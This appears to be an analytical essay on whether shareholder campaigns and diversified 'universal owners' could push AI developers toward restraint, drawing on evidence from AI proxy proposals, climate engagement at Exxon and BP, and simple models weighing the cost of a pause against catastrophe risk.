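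A pause that costs $1 billion and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster has the same expected costs and benefits as the model's example. But real investors disagree enormously about that chance, whereas investors in the model know how much harm the company does. Investors in the model also cast their own votes, and those votes bind the company. At real AI developers, votes on AI are mostly advisory, and founders can often outvote everyone else. An index manager votes on its investors' behalf, and if it judges each proposal by one company's returns, it would count the $1 billion and leave out most of the harm.

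Divestment can also reduce support for restraint in later votes, since the investors who sell are the most likely to have voted for it. An investor who wants a pause should usually keep Microsoft or Amazon shares and vote them. Selling gives up much less influence at Alphabet or Meta, where that vote can't change the result.

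## What investor campaigns have changed, in AI and before it

An investor who keeps Microsoft shares in order to vote them is betting that companies respond to pressure. AI companies have responded mostly by publishing more information. In one case, Microsoft stopped providing some services to a military customer, though journalists influenced that decision more than shareholders did. Campaigns over climate and corporate governance have a longer record, and researchers have studied them much more closely.

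### What AI companies published under pressure

The AFL-CIO's 2024 deals with Disney and Comcast are the clearest concessions AI proposals have won. The Comcast proposal, reproduced in PRI's *AI Transparency Report at Comcast Corp*, asked for a public report on the company's use of AI, the board's oversight of that use, and any ethical guidelines the company had adopted. The supporting statement went further, arguing that companies should not use AI to "replace or supplant the creative work of professional writers". The federation settled for disclosure and withdrew both proposals after the companies agreed to publish more, according to *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks* (Hudson, 2024).

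Investors deserve some credit for this, but SEC staff and Hollywood's strikes also helped. In January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Disney keep the proposal off its ballot, as Reuters' *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024) reported, so Disney had to choose between a vote and a deal. The strikes had also made AI an awkward subject for both companies. The writers' strike lasted almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, while the pension trust that filed the proposals won only a promise of information.

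Such deals may now be harder to get. Filers had withdrawn 54 environmental and social proposals by June 30, 2026, compared with 132 a year earlier, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026). Filers submitted fewer proposals in 2026, but companies also seem less willing to negotiate because they expect low votes. An offer to withdraw a proposal is worth little to a company that expects to defeat it easily. (The earlier trend is unclear. The same article describes a third year of decline, while the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proxy Season Highlights* (2025) counts about 160 withdrawals of all kinds in 2025, up from 66. Filers often withdraw proposals without announcing it, so any count is incomplete.)

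After the AFL-CIO's proposal won 37.5 percent of the vote at Apple in February 2024, the company published the AI principles and training-data information that later satisfied Vanguard. But Apple was launching its first big set of generative AI features and would have had to tell customers something about them anyway, though the vote may have made the disclosures more detailed.

Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, as it had promised in July 2023 as part of voluntary commitments to the White House. Arjuna Capital's proposal on misinformation won 21 percent of the vote in December 2023, after Microsoft had made that promise, so the government deserves more credit for the report than shareholders do. The NLPC's proposal on training data won a larger share, 36 percent, in December 2024, but seems to have achieved less. A year later, the NLPC complained that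 Microsoft had made only minimal changes.

### Military customers at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry is the closest a large AI developer has come to giving up revenue during an investor campaign. Microsoft had found no evidence of a breach in its first review, which it began after employees and the public raised concerns about press reports.

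Microsoft shareholders filed their proposal on customers' misuse of AI before the decisive evidence appeared. Fifty-nine of them filed it on July 1, 2025, according to a campaign leaflet, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*. They held more than $80 million of stock, about 0.002 percent of the company. In August, *The Guardian* and two partner publications exposed an Israeli intelligence unit's use of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft acted within two months, and Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) attributes this to the company's review of *The Guardian*'s allegations.

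Journalists therefore look like the main cause of the change, since they found what Microsoft's own review had missed. Employees were probably the next most important, because they had been protesting for more than a year and could disrupt the company's work, which the owners of 0.002 percent of its shares could not. No regulator appears to have ordered the change. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, by the campaign group AFSC, lists shareholders among those applying pressure but also treats the press investigation as the trigger.

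Shareholders may have had more influence on what followed. *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (Combs, 2025) reported that their proposal lost in December, but it won 26.3 percent of the vote. Microsoft published a summary of its second review the following June, when the filers could bring the proposal back for another vote.

Microsoft gave up little. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by Microsoft workers, complained that the vast majority of the contract remained in place. *The Guardian* reported that the intelligence unit planned to move some of its data to Amazon. If it did, Microsoft lost business without ending the surveillance. A developer that holds back a dangerous model faces the same problem if a competitor is ready to release one.

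A company can easily drop a voluntary commitment, as Google did with its pledge on AI weapons. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. No investor campaign at a large AI developer has won a comparable promise to forgo revenue. But Google dropped the pledge in February 2025 without a shareholder vote, and two senior executives defended the new policy by citing global competition for leadership in AI.

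### Whether companies would have changed anyway

These cases are hard to judge because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the investors. Comparing it with companies the investors didn't target helps, but introduces selection bias. Investors may choose companies that are already under public pressure or inclined to agree, and those companies might have improved more than others anyway.

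*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, examines one large asset manager's private talks with 613 US companies from 1999 to 2009. The manager got the change it wanted in 18 percent of 2,152 attempts. It succeeded in 24 percent of attempts on corporate governance but only 13 percent of those on environmental and social matters. Success usually took two or three contacts and a median of one year.

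In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 2.3 percent on average, and by 7.1 percent when the talks succeeded. The researchers found no market reaction when talks failed.

To account for selection, the study compared the targets with similar companies, and successful engagements with failed ones. This rules out some explanations, but a company whose management is improving may be more likely both to agree to a request and to do well on the stock market. The returns are therefore weak evidence that engagement makes companies more valuable. The success rates are more useful here. Companies agreed more often when they cared about their reputation and had the capacity to change, so investors probably succeeded most where change was easiest.

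Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign fund, tested its own influence in its *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025). It took 59 companies that had no credible net-zero target when it began pressing them on climate, and paired each with a company of similar size and emissions in the same country and industry. It also looked at companies that had narrowly missed its engagement list because they contributed slightly less to its portfolio's emissions.

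| Group | Counting starts | Companies | Set a target by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the fund engaged | When talks began, from October 2021 | 59 | 17 percent |
| Matched companies | Same dates | 59 | 7 percent |
| Companies that narrowly missed the list | October 2021 | 55 | 16 percent |
| The same, without earlier adopters | January 2023 | 48 | 4 percent |
| The same, without earlier adopters | April 2023 | 46 | 2 percent |

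The gap between 17 and 7 percent amounts to six companies, few enough that chance could explain it. The other comparisons depend heavily on the starting date. Most of the companies in the October 2021 group that set targets did so during the boom before 2023, when many companies were making such pledges without any push from the fund. That group also had about 43 months to act, while the fund had been talking to the companies it engaged for an average of 26. Starting the comparison in 2023 corrects for this but leaves out the boom, from which some of the engaged companies benefited. The fund probably had some effect, though a much smaller one than the gap between 17 and 2 percent suggests.

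The fund did worst with technology companies, where by its own count it at least partly achieved 29 percent of its climate objectives, compared with 54 to 68 percent in other sectors. Many of these objectives were modest, such as explaining the fund's views or learning about a company's plans.

### Proposals that lose and proposals that narrowly pass

No AI proposal at a large developer has passed, so it matters whether a losing proposal can change anything. In *ESG and firm value effects of shareholder proposals*, Busch, Scheitza and colleagues (2023) studied more than 7,000 proposals filed from 2006 to 2020. They matched companies that received proposals with similar companies that did not, then compared how the two groups changed (difference-in-differences). IPE reports that, in the version published in 2025, the targets' ESG scores rose by 8 percent relative to the other companies, and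 their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) fell by 11 percent. These changes followed even when the filer withdrew the proposal, the company omitted it or shareholders voted it down.

The researchers conclude that filing a proposal can itself change managers' priorities, which would be encouraging for people who file AI proposals. But the same result could appear if filers chose companies that were already about to improve. In that case, the fate of the proposal would make little difference, whereas if proposals caused the improvement, those that won a high vote or a negotiated promise should presumably have done more than those that companies struck from the ballot. Matching companies on past performance can't fully rule out this selection effect, because it doesn't capture what managers were already planning.

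The targeted companies' social performance did not measurably improve, which is relevant to AI because most AI proposals concern social issues such as privacy, jobs and human rights. Proposals also had more effect when they came from investors with no explicit sustainability agenda. The University of Hamburg's *Does Shareholder Signaling Matter for Corporate Strategy?* (2025) suggests that companies may have seen these proposals as more financially serious. A proposal on dangerous AI models might therefore have more effect if it came from an ordinary fund manager than from a religious order or a campaign group.

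Companies' ratings can improve without their conduct improving. *Shareholder Activism on Climate Change* (Diaz-Rainey, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) examined 944 climate proposals at 343 US companies and also used a matched comparison group. From the year before a proposal to two years after it, the targets' environmental ratings rose by 19 percent relative to the other companies, while their emissions fell by a statistically insignificant 1 percent. Investors also reacted badly to proposals that looked expensive, such as requests to cut emissions, and would probably see a proposal to delay an AI model as expensive too.

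Close votes are a better test of what passing a proposal achieves. Companies where a proposal wins 50.1 percent should closely resemble those where it wins 49.9 percent, so a sharp difference between them afterwards is probably due to the result. *The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) used this method on 3,984 governance proposals from 1997 to 2007. Shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed gained 1.3 percent on the day of the vote relative to those where one narrowly failed. Passing made the board more likely to adopt a proposal, but not certain to, so the estimated value of adopting one was higher, at 2.8 percent. In earlier research cited in the article, boards carried out 31.1 percent of the proposals that passed and 3.2 percent of those that failed.

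After a proposal passed, companies also made fewer acquisitions and spent less on capital projects. Shareholders can evidently slow a company's expansion, but these proposals mostly gave them more power over managers, for example by removing defences against takeovers. Shareholders probably wanted less spending because they thought managers were wasting money, and that would not be a reason to stop an AI project they expected to be profitable. The method does not measure the effect of proposals that win only 10 or 20 percent of the vote, as most AI proposals do.

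Another test became possible in November 2021, when SEC staff unexpectedly made it harder for companies to omit climate proposals. The change affected all heavy emitters at once, whether or not filers thought them promising targets, which reduces selection bias. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2026) found that the heaviest emitters talked more with shareholders afterwards but did not measurably cut their emissions or pledge to. They lost about $26 billion in market value, or 1.6 percent on average. The researchers think investors feared tougher government policy rather than the proposals, because the losses were related to a company's emissions and not to whether it received proposals. The study tests only the additional proposals that the new policy allowed, which may have been weaker than earlier ones.

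### Climate Action 100+

Climate campaigns are the closest test of whether investors can make a company produce less of something profitable. The largest was Climate Action 100+, which by 2023 had more than 700 members managing $68 trillion. Together, the members held an average of 19.5 percent of the shares of each company they targeted. By comparison, the investors who wrote to Alphabet in 2026 about governments' use of its technology held about 0.05 percent of the company's shares.

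Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, used the unusual way the coalition chose its targets to test whether it caused companies to change. The coalition first listed the 100 largest emitters among public companies, regardless of whether they seemed willing to change. Six months later it added 61 others at its discretion, without publishing clear criteria. Selection bias is much less likely among the first 100, so if the coalition had an effect, it should appear there.

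| Outcome | First 100 companies | 61 hand-picked companies |
|---|---|---|
| Climate disclosure | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Carbon intensity | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Targets for 2025 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Targets for 2035 | No significant effect | More ambitious |
| Targets for 2050 | Weak evidence of more ambition | More ambitious |

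The coalition thus had its clearest apparent success with companies that may already have been planning to set targets, and only with targets for dates when most of their current managers will have left. It did not reliably have more effect where its members held more shares. Hastreiter works for a centre that supplies data to the coalition, which makes his negative findings more credible. He acknowledges that Chuah and colleagues found lower carbon intensity among the targeted companies in 2025, but he thinks the comparison companies faced different obstacles to cutting emissions.

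The coalition's own account is more favourable. Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026) points to emerging evidence that companies advance faster on emissions goals when several investors engage with them over a long period. Sustainable Investor's *AUM in Action* reports that, of 164 companies the coalition assessed, 69 percent had cut emissions from their operations and purchased energy over three years, though only 8 percent had published credible plans for meeting their own targets. These figures do not show what the companies would have done without the coalition.

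Targets may also be a poor guide to what companies do. Among 1,972 large companies, the number with long-term net-zero commitments rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) found little evidence that large or immediate emission cuts followed, although its estimates were consistent with gradual ones. Some companies improved how they managed climate risk, but often started before they announced the target. An AI developer's safety framework could likewise reflect precautions the company was already taking, without showing what it would later give up for safety.

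### Exxon and BP

Engine No. 1 went further than any shareholder proposal when it won three of the twelve seats on Exxon's board in 2021. It had criticized both Exxon's financial record and the company's preparations for a world that used less oil, so investors could support Engine No. 1's candidates without wanting Exxon to shrink.

In January 2022 Exxon set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal excluded emissions from the fuel its customers burn, which account for most of the emissions from oil. The next year it agreed to buy the shale producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Exxon's output rose from about 3.7 million barrels of oil and gas equivalent a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024, though some investors had hoped it would produce less oil. The three new directors could not have outvoted the other nine, and may not have wanted to, since Russia's invasion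 of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices and made extra production very profitable. They may have improved Exxon's decisions in other ways.

Exxon also became more aggressive towards filers. In January 2024 it sued Arjuna Capital, which was then running the AI misinformation campaign, and Follow This, a Dutch shareholder group. Their proposal, quoted by Matsusaka and colleagues, requested an advisory vote on speeding up Exxon's emission cuts and publishing new targets and timetables. Exxon sued without first asking SEC staff whether it could omit the proposal. The filers withdrew it, but Exxon kept the case going until Arjuna promised not to file such proposals at Exxon again. In June 2024 the judge dismissed the suit without deciding whether Exxon could have omitted the proposal. A small firm that asked an AI developer to delay a model would have to consider the risk of a similar lawsuit.

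BP is a more direct test because it promised to produce less. In 2020 it said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. In February 2023, after a year of record profits, it reduced the planned cut to 25 percent. Two years later it abandoned the cut and planned to increase production. By then BP's shares had lagged behind its rivals', and Elliott, a hedge fund known for forceful campaigns, had bought a large stake.

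Some of BP's investors therefore helped to end its restraint, and others left. Hastreiter notes that the Church of England, a founding member of Climate Action 100+, sold its shares in oil and gas companies after BP and Shell weakened their targets in 2023. BP found its promise hardest to keep when its product became more valuable. An AI developer that promised to hold back would face the same temptation each time its models became more profitable, and a hedge fund could make the same argument to the developer's shareholders.

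### How often investors won each kind of change

Investors have had the most success getting companies to disclose information and the least success persuading them to give up revenue. This ranking is rough because the figures below are based on different definitions of success.

| Change | Earlier campaigns | AI campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Norway's fund at least partly achieved 26 percent of its climate disclosure objectives | Disney, Comcast and UnitedHealth promised to publish more |
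| Policy or target | The fund at least partly achieved 22 percent of its objectives | 19 of 44 companies published their first AI principles after a coalition targeted them |
| Board and governance | One asset manager succeeded in 24 percent of its attempts on governance; Engine No. 1 won three seats at Exxon | No AI proposal to change a board at a large developer has passed |
| Forgone revenue | BP promised to cut output, then dropped the plan | Microsoft cut off some services to one customer, mainly because of press reports |

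Requests for disclosure and requests for policies succeed at similar rates, perhaps because a company can often satisfy either by publishing a document. The ethical AI coalition's apparent success rate of 43 percent is high partly because AI principles are easy to write.

Governance is harder to classify. The asset manager that Dimson, Karakaş and Li studied succeeded more often on governance than on environmental and social matters, so shareholders can change how companies are run. But the manager's requests rarely resembled Engine No. 1's campaign to replace directors against the board's wishes.

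Proposal outcomes also support this ranking. Diaz-Rainey and colleagues found that filers were more likely to negotiate and withdraw climate proposals about disclosure, while proposals about a company's operations were more likely to go to a vote. Managers seem more willing to negotiate over disclosure than over operations.

Investors have had less success in getting companies to give up revenue than the figures for carbon intensity suggest. A growing company can cut its emissions per dollar of sales while emitting as much as before, and Busch and colleagues found no change in the total emissions of companies that received carbon proposals. Norges Bank Investment Management cites a 2024 study by Derrien and colleagues in which emissions fell after investors engaged with companies on climate risk, but only emissions from the companies' own operations and the energy they bought. For an oil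 company, this excludes emissions from the fuel it sells, which are the largest share and which it could reduce only by selling less. An AI developer could similarly make each model safer while releasing so many more, or such powerful ones, that the total danger increased.

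## Whether diversified owners gain from restraint

Investors have rarely persuaded a company to give up revenue, but some might be richer if they did. A pension fund that owns shares in every large company loses a little when an AI developer slows down, but could lose a great deal if that developer caused a disaster. Under universal-owner theory, the fund should compare the two losses. Whether restraint benefits the fund depends mostly on how likely the disaster is and whether other developers would cause it anyway.

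### The universal-owner argument

Robert Monks and Nell Minow put forward the idea of the universal owner in the 1990s, and James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed it in 2000. Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, quotes Hawley and Williams's description of an investor that in effect "owns" the economy, and so loses money from its failures and profits from its improvement.

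Diversification protects an investor from problems at a single company. If Burger King loses customers to McDonald's, a fund that owns both loses little. Owning more companies doesn't help in a financial crisis, which hurts nearly every holding at once. Gordon (2022) argues in *Systematic Stewardship* that index funds should therefore focus less on improving single companies and more on reducing these shared risks, even at some cost to expected returns. His clearest example is a bank so large that its failure would reduce the value of the rest of the portfolio. If a hedge fund pressed the bank to take bigger risks, Gordon thinks an index fund should consider siding with the bank's managers.

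By the same reasoning, an index fund should defend a board that delayed a dangerous AI model against a hedge fund that wanted the model released. To do so, the index fund would only have to vote for the existing directors.

In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) supposes that BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent, and that their shares fall by 20 percent. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies, but a climate model suggests that it would avoid $9.7 billion of damage to its portfolio. Gordon notes that such examples are fragile because other producers, including state-owned ones, might pump the oil instead. On Condon's figures, BlackRock would lose money if other producers offset more than about 35 percent of the cut.

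The broadest version of the theory, from the advocacy group The Shareholder Commons, is that a company's conduct threatens diversified investors if it harms the economy, even if it makes the company more valuable in the long run. This is a stronger argument for restraint than the claim that caution is good for a developer's business, because it still applies when recklessness is profitable.

Some writers have extended the argument to AI. Jon Lukomnik and Hawley list AI as a systemic risk alongside climate change and drug-resistant infections, according to Gosling. UAO Research argues that a universal owner holds the AI build-out "whether it wants to or not", and so has to try to govern the risk. *Rewiring Corporate Law* proposes that most companies should maximise their own value, while shareholders who think about whole portfolios should restrain only the few "central" ones whose failures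 spread through the economy. It was written with climate change and financial crises in mind, but a frontier developer could well be one of those companies.

### An illustrative portfolio

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose AI developers make up 15 percent of a pension fund's portfolio, and restraint cuts their value by 20 percent, so the fund loses 3 percent. Suppose also that an AI disaster would destroy 60 percent of the portfolio. The fund then gains from restraint if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 5 percentage points, because 5 percent of 60 is 3.

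Developers outside the portfolio may carry on and replace some of the danger that the others removed. If they replace three quarters of the safety gained, restraint has to lower the probability by 20 points before replacement to leave 5 points afterwards. In general:

required reduction = a × c / (d × (1 − s))

Here, *a* is the developers' share of the portfolio, *c* is the fall in their value, *d* is the share of the portfolio that a disaster would destroy, and *s* is the share of the safety gain that rivals offset. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

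| Change to the example | Points needed, no replacement | Points needed, three quarters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 |
| Developers are 5 percent of the portfolio | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Developers are 35 percent of the portfolio | 11.7 | 46.7 |
| Developers lose 4 percent of their value | 1 | 4 |
| Developers lose 40 percent of their value | 10 | 40 |
| Other holdings also lose 2 percent | 7.8 | 31.3 |
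| A disaster destroys 30 percent of the portfolio | 10 | 40 |
| A disaster destroys the whole portfolio | 3 | 12 |

A 20 percent fall in value is large for a short delay. If investors require a return of 8 percent a year and a pause postpones all of a developer's profits by six months, the company loses about 4 percent of its value. The fund then needs a reduction of only one point. Postponing the profits by almost three years would lower the company's value by 20 percent, and a much shorter pause might do the same if customers left for good.

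The 60 percent loss is also open to question. According to Gordon, the S&P 500 fell by roughly half in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and has since more than recovered. A lasting loss of 60 percent would be far worse. The calculation stops making sense at the extreme, because an investor who counted only money would treat human extinction as no worse than the stock market going to zero.

The effect of replacement depends on whether the fund owns the rivals. Rivals in the portfolio would take over the restrained developers' customers and also create the same kinds of danger, and the fund would recover part of its 3 percent loss. If these rivals replaced three quarters of both the business and the danger, the fund would again need a reduction of only 5 points. Rivals outside the portfolio are a bigger problem because the fund is exposed to the danger they create without sharing in their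 profits.

### Owning all the competitors

A fund that owns competing developers has less reason to want a race than the developers do. If Microsoft beats Alphabet to a profitable model, the fund gains on its Microsoft shares and loses on its Alphabet shares. Such shared ownership is common. According to a Jotwell review of Condon's article, the chance that two competitors share a shareholder with at least 5 percent of both is more than 90 percent, over five times the 1994 figure.

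Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs and compares the pace they choose separately with the common pace that would maximise their combined value. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. An investor who owned all three labs, and nothing else, would prefer the common pace.

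Each lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by enough. Under a common rule, the required reduction is r, the monthly discount rate. For a racing lab it is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning. The discount rate is multiplied by N because a racing lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The rest of the formula is the lab's reward for taking the prize from its rivals, which is worth nothing to an investor who owns all the labs. With Gan's figures, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month under a common rule and 8.3 percent a month for a racing lab.

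The model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the labs race through the most dangerous period in 18 months. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 percent. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to about 4 percent. In the 75 percent case, a lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves only 27 percent of the common rule's reduction. This is close to the one quarter left in the portfolio example, which assumes that rivals replace the other three quarters.

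Gan's model leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers, so it probably understates the cost of delay. It also leaves out losses outside the labs, which a universal owner would want to count. The results show how strong a common owner's motive for restraint might be, but not that a real investor could impose the slower pace.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a greater risk of catastrophe can fail to stop a race when it threatens every competitor, because a company that stops is still exposed to the risk from its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that many AI companies probably see falling behind as a more pressing threat to their survival than rare disasters.

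Investors who own shares in competing companies have different interests from the companies themselves, but there is little sign that they have eased the AI race. The big index managers own shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and all four still compete hard. Economists have found signs that common ownership reduces competition among airlines and banks. But Gordon notes that many legal scholars are sceptical, partly because asset managers are reluctant to use their power.

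That power also has limits. Founders control Alphabet and Meta, OpenAI has no public shareholders, and Beijing has far more influence over Chinese developers than American index funds do. UAO Research describes universal owners as "long the risk, short the votes". On climate change, *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) similarly objects that most companies, including most carbon emitters, are private or have a controlling owner.

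Antitrust law is the other obstacle. In 2022 Gordon did not think it was a serious one, because preventing damage to the whole economy helps consumers as well as shareholders. That looks too confident now that a judge has allowed most of the coal suit against the big index managers to proceed. Gan suggests that regulators could distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

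Investors can act together more safely by lobbying for regulation, because US antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government even if the proposed rule would reduce output. A rule binding every American developer would also leave fewer rivals to offset the safety gained. Gordon proposes a trade association for this lobbying, though he doubts that asset managers have as much influence over legislators as over company managers.

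The industry's latest joint commitments don't limit speed. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but has no penalties. Gan concludes that the audits could reduce the danger but that the accord would not slow the race, since each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up.

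### The case that investors will resist restraint

Many diversified investors are heavily exposed to AI. US shares make up about 64 percent of a leading global index, up from 42 percent in 2010, according to Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* (2026). Ten American companies account for about a quarter of the index. Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026) puts the seven biggest technology companies at roughly 35 percent of the S&P 500, compared with about 12 percent a decade ago. If restraint cut the value of all seven by a fifth, it would have to lower the probability of disaster by nearly 12 percentage points for a fund that tracked the S&P 500 to break even.

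A pause would also hurt other companies in the portfolio. Cambridge Associates points out that many of the chipmakers, utilities and industrial companies that have done well depend on the same spending on AI. Bonds offer less protection than they used to because AI companies are borrowing heavily to build, as UAO Research notes.

Delay also postpones whatever AI would do for other companies, such as cutting their costs or helping them develop drugs. If the other 85 percent of the example portfolio lost 2 percent, the cost of restraint would rise by more than half. Investors who accept the theory may still not think slower AI development is safer. The Universal Owners Council's *Response to Consultation*, written for an international body of financial regulators, supports the view that failing to adopt AI can itself create risk, though it discusses financial institutions that use AI, not developers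 that pause.

A manager who supports a pause would have to explain a loss this quarter and could never prove that the pause had prevented a disaster. Gordon concedes that managers may do too little to reduce systematic risk because doing so doesn't visibly bring in new money. Index managers already have little incentive to confront companies, and this weakens it further. An active manager with more AI shares than the index would also fall behind competitors, and might lose clients long before anyone knew whether the pause had been wise.

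Gordon doesn't think legal duties prevent shareholders from supporting restraint. Shareholders may generally vote as they like, and investors already back governance rules that suit most companies but harm a few. But an asset manager owes a duty to the clients in each of its funds. People who bought a technology fund would bear much of the cost of a pause and get little of the protection. Tallarita argues that managers of dozens of funds with opposing interests would face serious conflicts.

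Condon points out that a pension fund that pays everyone from a single pool mostly avoids that conflict. Even in such a fund, a worker about to retire has less to gain from preventing a distant disaster than one who is 25. ECGI's *The Battle for Investor Influence* reports that Condon has since emphasised antitrust scrutiny, legal duties and managers' own interests as barriers, and has said that no single investor takes responsibility.

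A purely financial test would also reject some restraint that would greatly benefit the world. Gordon cites Condon's estimate that the emission cuts in her example would be worth $913 billion to society. BlackRock's $9.7 billion is about 1 percent of that. An investor in AI developers would likewise count damage to its portfolio but ignore most of the harm to everyone else.

### What would settle the disagreement

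Gosling offers a useful test of a universal owner's goal, based on whether it would plausibly improve the portfolio's risk-adjusted returns and whether investors can plausibly achieve it. He doubts that limiting global warming to 1.5°C meets either condition. Net Zero Investor's *WWFD What Would a Fiduciary Do* replies that these are practical problems, not objections in principle, and that trustees have a duty to guard against risks they can't diversify away. That seems right, but a trustee deciding how to vote on AI still has to solve the practical problems.

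Returns depend most on the probability of disaster. The next table shows the largest fall in the developers' value that the fund could accept. It keeps the example's 15 and 60 percent and assumes that restraint halves the probability of disaster before any replacement.

| Probability of disaster without restraint (percent) | Largest acceptable fall, no replacement (percent) | Largest acceptable fall, three quarters replaced (percent) |
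|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 75 | 100 | 37.5 |

Informed people disagree across nearly this whole range. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, a forecasting group's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's 75 percent for a full-speed race. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave five of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. These figures cover different events and periods, and many catastrophes would destroy much less than 60 percent of a portfolio.

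An investor who accepts the researchers' median risk estimates could justify a fairly cheap six-month pause by the whole industry if it halved the danger, though that is a lot to expect from such a short pause. If the risk is 5 percent, restraint that costs developers a fifth of their value pays off only if it eliminates the risk. If the risk is 25 percent or more, the financial case is strong unless rivals offset most of the safety gained.

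Investors may keep financing behaviour that risks a shared loss even if they all fear that loss and think it highly probable. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who demand compensation for exposure to such a loss but take its probability as given, because none of them can change it alone.

There is less evidence about replacement. Gan's 27 percent figure comes from a model. In that model, when one lab slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of their value, and speed up if it is smaller. Investors could learn more by asking developers how they would respond if a competitor paused, though companies have good reason not to answer honestly.

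Whether investors would use their votes this way depends partly on the people whose money they manage. In a 2024 survey of 378 customers by PensionBee, a British pension provider, 72 percent wanted shareholders to use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI. According to FF News' *Shareholders Of Tech Giants Fail To Address Pension Savers’ Concerns Surrounding AI*, 45 percent of PensionBee's customers supported the proposal for an AI committee at Amazon, which won about 10 percent of the vote. Savers evidently want more oversight than their managers vote for, but they might not accept a smaller pension in exchange for a pause.

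Large owners could help by saying what they would accept. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho urge developers to work openly with regulators, but they don't say whether Norway's fund would support a developer that paused.

A fall in a developer's shares after a safety delay would measure only the cost to that company. A diversified owner's overall gain or loss would also depend on what happened to rivals and to the rest of its portfolio. In the example, a rise of about 3.5 percent in the other holdings would cancel a 20 percent fall in the developers.
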